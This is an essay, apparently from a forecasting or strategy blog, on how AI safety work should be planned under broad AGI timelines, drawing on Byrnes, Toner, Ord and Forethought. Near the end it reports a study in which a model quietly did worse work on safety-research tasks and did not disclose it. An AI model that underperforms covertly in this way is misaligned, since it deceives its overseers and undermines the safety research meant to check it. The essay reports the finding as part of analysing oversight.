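Byrnes made this case in 2025, in his exchange with the physicist who doubted that AI would soon replace scientists. He wants people to plan as far ahead as 2040, and even 2055, as they already do in other fields. People routinely discuss what climate change will do by 2055 or 2100, and one American military programme has plans that run into the 2080s. Climate change would be worse today if nobody had funded renewable energy research more than thirty years ago.

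Byrnes also recalls how fast AI has changed. Seven years before he wrote, there were no large language models as we now know them. Thirteen years before, deep learning was a minor field and people used graphics chips mainly for graphics. The next method may already exist in some obscure form that barely works on toy problems. He thinks that by the time outsiders hear of it, it could be as little as two years from surpassing people at everything, though he says his point would hold even if the figure were ten or 25 years.

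None of this assumes that today's chatbots are about to become AGI. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, does not expect language models to get that far, though he declined to argue the point there. In a note added in June 2026, he compared them to chess engines, which get much better every couple of years but will never take over the world. He still thinks ten or twenty years is plenty of time for people to invent, refine and scale up a method that does not exist yet. In his view, refusing to prepare because AGI might not come is like leaving a space heater beside the curtains because nobody can guarantee a fire.

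Byrnes picked the periods that best suit his argument. Between 1982 and 1995, expert systems boomed and collapsed, Japan spent a decade trying and failing to build intelligent computers, and AI changed a great deal without coming obviously closer to AGI. But he only needs to show that thirty years is enough time for AI's methods to change once or twice, and the record since 1982 supports that.

### What the inference needs

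The inference from early safety work to work now doesn't depend on the early work having succeeded. Even if all the safety papers written before 2015 had turned out to be useless, writing them could still have been reasonable, and so could writing similar ones today, if the researchers had good grounds to expect that some would last.

The number of people who should work on a danger also depends on how much useful work there is to do, not only on how likely the danger is. An 8% chance of AGI within thirty years was high for something that might kill everyone, but the evidence of 1995 justified only five to ten people, because there was so little for more to do. The history shows that some useful work can be done decades ahead. Omohundro's argument about off switches and the theorem on shaping rewards outlasted the AI of their day, though the safety rules for logical planners did not.

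The field is also far more crowded now. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety today, compared with the ten who might have started in 1995. If doubling a year's effort yields only 23% more progress, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, an extra person now adds about a twenty-fifth of what the tenth would have added then. But if someone now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, that is about six times the 8% figure for 1995. The chance of studying the right kind of system may also have risen from one in ten to one in two, a further factor of five. Together these two changes multiply the expected value of work by about thirty, which roughly cancels the effect of crowding. Someone who shares Byrnes's doubts about language models would put the chance of studying the right kind of system below one in two, and should conclude that the work of most extra researchers is worth less now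 than that of the first few would have been in 1995.

### Any distant danger?

The most serious objection to Byrnes is that his reasoning would justify work on any distant danger. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. By the same reasoning, a reader could have said that nobody could rule out thinking machines by 1873, and founded an institute to control them.

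For a reader in 1843, though, suppose the chance of AGI within thirty years was one in 1,000, and the chance of studying anything relevant to it was also one in 1,000. Multiplied together, these give one in a million. For 1995, an 8% chance of AGI and a one in ten chance of studying the right thing give one in 125, which is 8,000 times higher. The figures for 1843 are invented, but any sensible figures would give a far lower chance for 1843 than for 1995.

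The objection works better against people who rely only on the size of the disaster. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One reader replied that, with so many possible decades, each starts with far less than a 1% chance, and that there is little evidence to raise it for this one. If a tiny probability were enough whenever the stakes were high, Lovelace's reader would have been right to found the institute. But the evidence has changed since 1843, and anyone who still gives superintelligence less than a 1% chance in the next thirty years has to explain why the progress since 2012 barely raises the probability.

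### What "long" timelines now mean

Also, fewer people now expect to wait thirty years. Toner (2025) observed in April that even "long" timelines had become remarkably short.

Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30, and preferred to work on present problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that it had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, many of the doubters were saying that human-level AI was 10 or 20 years away, as people with short timelines used to say. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a well-known sceptic of short timelines, gave 2045 as his median date for AI that can do all remote work. Over five years, the average forecast on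 the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

Toner thinks the old disagreement made sense, because one side wanted to prepare and the other thought preparing would be a waste of time. If the sceptics now accept a timeline of 10 or 20 years for advanced AI, they have accepted the premise behind the other side's case for starting at once.

One reader replied that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knew in technology, and said that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI would soon take their jobs. Another, commenting on Toner's site, cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would lead to AGI. That result doesn't show when they expect AGI. Byrnes agrees with the 76% and still thinks nobody can rule out AGI within 20 years.

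Some informed people expect AGI to take much longer. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a median of about 2075. But even that forecast includes a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the first 10 to 15 years, higher than a careful person in 1995 would have given for the following 10 to 15 years.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Experts who know the evidence disagree with each other, and they bring insights from different fields, so nobody is in a position to dismiss half of them. Most of these experts are also very unsure.

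Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisational shift. His rough test is that it could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. So he gives a one in ten chance that it arrives before about 2029, and the same chance that few if any people alive now will see it.

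Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is famous for short timelines, but his forecast is also broad. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches the best human experts at almost every cognitive task, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range ends after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. On this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

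Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which they probably won't do until it is too late for anything but a crude response.

A later arrival also gives the world more time to change. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. People who want their work to matter in that world should spend less time on AI news, be less eager to please whoever is in power now, and avoid saying things that will look foolish if nothing dramatic has happened by then. Many newspapers reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, so readers may decide in 2028 that the whole worry was a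 mistake.

When timelines are broad, projects that take several years to have an effect can still be worthwhile. Ord lists founding a research field, organisation or movement, writing a book, doing foundational research or a PhD, changing career, rising through a government, and training students. A book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A project that needed twelve years would keep about half. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, he guesses that a project needing five to ten years to have its effect would still be the best choice about half the time.

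He supports this with examples from his own life. In 2009 he helped start Giving What We Can, which more than 10,000 people have joined by pledging part of their income to effective charities. Ten years ago he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and now governments compete for people who work on it. These are successes that he remembers, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. The arithmetic about the book doesn't depend on them, but it is slightly generous, because a book published one year before transformative AI has much less time to influence anyone than one published ten years before.

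### Whether to concentrate on the short case

One of Ord's readers agreed that the uncertainty is wide but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The reader argued that fewer people have prepared for AGI to arrive early, that the danger is probably greater if it does, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. The reader added that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes later, and that the reverse is true less often.

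The history gives mixed support to that last claim. Christiano and his colleagues designed their method of learning from human preferences for the systems they had, and it carried over to chatbots, but Weld and Etzioni's own approach, also designed for the systems of its time, didn't carry over. Many people who had expected a sudden takeover offered the public no plans when ChatGPT was released and no takeover followed.

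Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage is the amount of good that a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right, however likely that date is. Forethought calculates it differently for two kinds of work:

- preventing an AI takeover: cut in risk × value of the future without a takeover
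- improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup: improvement × chance of avoiding a takeover

Two researchers then estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying the chances that four other things go right. Each cell shows both estimates.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
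| No other great catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think and bargain well | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

(Forethought prints slightly different totals for 2045. Its first one is 0.14, but the four figures above it multiply to 0.16.)

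The researchers rate 2027 worse than 2035 mainly because very fast progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 worse than 2035 because they think China would by then be more likely to lead, and that if China led, power would be more likely to end up in very few hands. By their estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027. If someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good there.

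Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years for work on improving the future in other ways.

The two researchers' estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of five, and they admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. A guess now about Chinese politics in 2045 is no better founded than a guess about neural networks was in 1995. The method is more useful than the numbers because it makes people ask what else has to go right for their own work to matter.

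Leverage still has to be multiplied by likelihood. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk twice as much if transformative AI came within five years as if it came between 2031 and 2038, but the later future is worth 1.4 times as much. Ord's forecast gives these periods about 20% and 30%, so the early case scores 0.40 (2 × 20%) and the later one 0.42 (1.4 × 30%), which is nearly a tie. Ord's reader put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50%. With that figure, the early case scores 1.0 and the later one at most 0.7, which would take all the remaining probability. Much of the dispute about where to concentrate is therefore about when transformative AI will arrive.

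People who concentrate on short timelines can also be tempted to gamble. A comment under *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* warns against high-risk plans that look good only to someone who is overconfident about when AGI will come. A reckless campaign that fails in 2027 would leave the field weaker in 2035, when it might have had more influence.

### Leaving the research to AI

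The newest argument for waiting is that if AI systems will soon do most safety research, people could save their effort and let those systems do it faster. This argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* shows what this argument assumes. In the additive model, the total is human work plus AI work. If humans supply 10 units and AI supplies 990, 10% more human work raises the total by only 0.1%, from 1,000 to 1,001. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, so the result is human understanding times AI effort. Raising human understanding by 10% then raises the result by 10%, however much work the AI does.

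Campaigners for a pause in AI development often make a similar assumption. Most of them admit that a pause could not last forever, so unless it were very long, they must expect safety research to go faster than it does now.

Which model fits better depends on how long AI will need expert supervisors. One participant in the 2025 discussion that followed doubted that a shortage of supervisors would hold research back for long. Another found language models useful only for questions that he or she could almost answer unaided, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one, and rejecting the wrong ones took some knowledge of the subject. That is one person's experience with the models of 2025, and better models may need less checking.

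OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a more troubling result. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research, and it did not say that it was doing worse work. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

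Running the AI for longer would not help, because it would produce false remedies as fast as real ones. This favours the multiplicative model, at least until someone finds a reliable automatic check. It also makes I. J. Good's 1965 condition relevant again: people can rely on a machine to tell them how to control it only if it is already docile.

### What people still have to do first

Before people hand safety research over to AI, they need ways to tell whether it is doing the research honestly. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and it includes reading a model's reasoning, monitoring its internal activity, and having models debate each other before a judge. One participant in the discussion of the two models would put this ahead of becoming an expert on any single problem, because better oversight helps with every problem. Another objected that nobody can yet measure the chance that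 a model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can say how much safer a monitor makes it. Both are probably right, which is a reason to work on measuring that risk as well as on building monitors.

The next priority is work that AI will not speed up much. A treaty takes time because governments have to trust one another, and drafting it faster doesn't build that trust. AI may not much speed up work on some conceptual problems either. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports his view that coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research, since someone also has to spot the important conceptual problems.

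People can also turn vague problems into ones that AI can work on. Researchers saw reward gaming in 1998, when a bicycle rode in circles, put it on a research agenda in 2016, and measured how often it happens in 2025. Each step made remedies easier for people or AI to test. Nobody has done this yet for many other worries, such as an AI that slowly changes what its users value. Spending a year finding a good test for that may achieve more than spending it on a remedy, because an AI could look for a remedy once the test exists.

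For funders, AI labour is a better reason to save. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, a funder can "employ" as many equally skilled copies as the money allows, without having to recruit. If progress is slow enough that people have human-level systems they can control for a long period, money saved now could buy a great deal of research. If the transition is very fast, funders might have only a few months to spend it.

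### The mix under short, medium and long timelines

The three dates suggest different uses for the next hundred people or $100 million. The shares below are judgements, with Ord's five-year mark and his median as the boundaries.

| Transformative AI arrives | Direct research | Field-building | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| After 2038 | 25% | 40% | 35% |

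If AI that could pose an existential risk arrives by 2031, most students who start a doctorate now will finish too late. Even at 20% annual growth, one person-year spent on recruiting becomes only about 2.5 person-years after five years, and about half that if many of the recruits would have joined anyway. The field should mostly hire people who already have the skills, and have them work on oversight and on detailed plans that use today's methods. In government, it should work with the officials already in office.

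The middle case is the most like 2015. Students who began then could have finished before ChatGPT was released, and the AI they trained on would have been similar enough to later systems for their skills to carry over. Direct research deserves a larger share now than it did in 2015, because there are capable models to test. Forethought adds that supporting candidates for junior political office makes sense on this timescale, because some will have risen to more important posts by 2035.

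If the wait lasts beyond 2038, the work should be closer to what was advised for 2005, with more teaching, outreach to students and patient work on institutions, including a safety field in China. The direct research should not depend too heavily on language models. The problem of side effects that Weld and Etzioni described remained relevant after their planner was obsolete, so a dataset of failures or a clear statement of a problem is more likely to stay useful than a remedy that fits one design. A few people should also study kinds of AI that hardly anyone expects to succeed, since in 1995 those would have included neural networks.

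Weighting the three rows by Ord's odds of about 20%, 30% and 50% gives roughly 40% for direct research and 30% each for field-building and institutions. This mix is for the whole field, and few individuals should divide their own time that way. A machine learning researcher with ten years' experience can contribute most in the short case and should probably work on oversight now. A first-year student can do little before 2031 whatever the odds, so they lose almost nothing by preparing for 2038.
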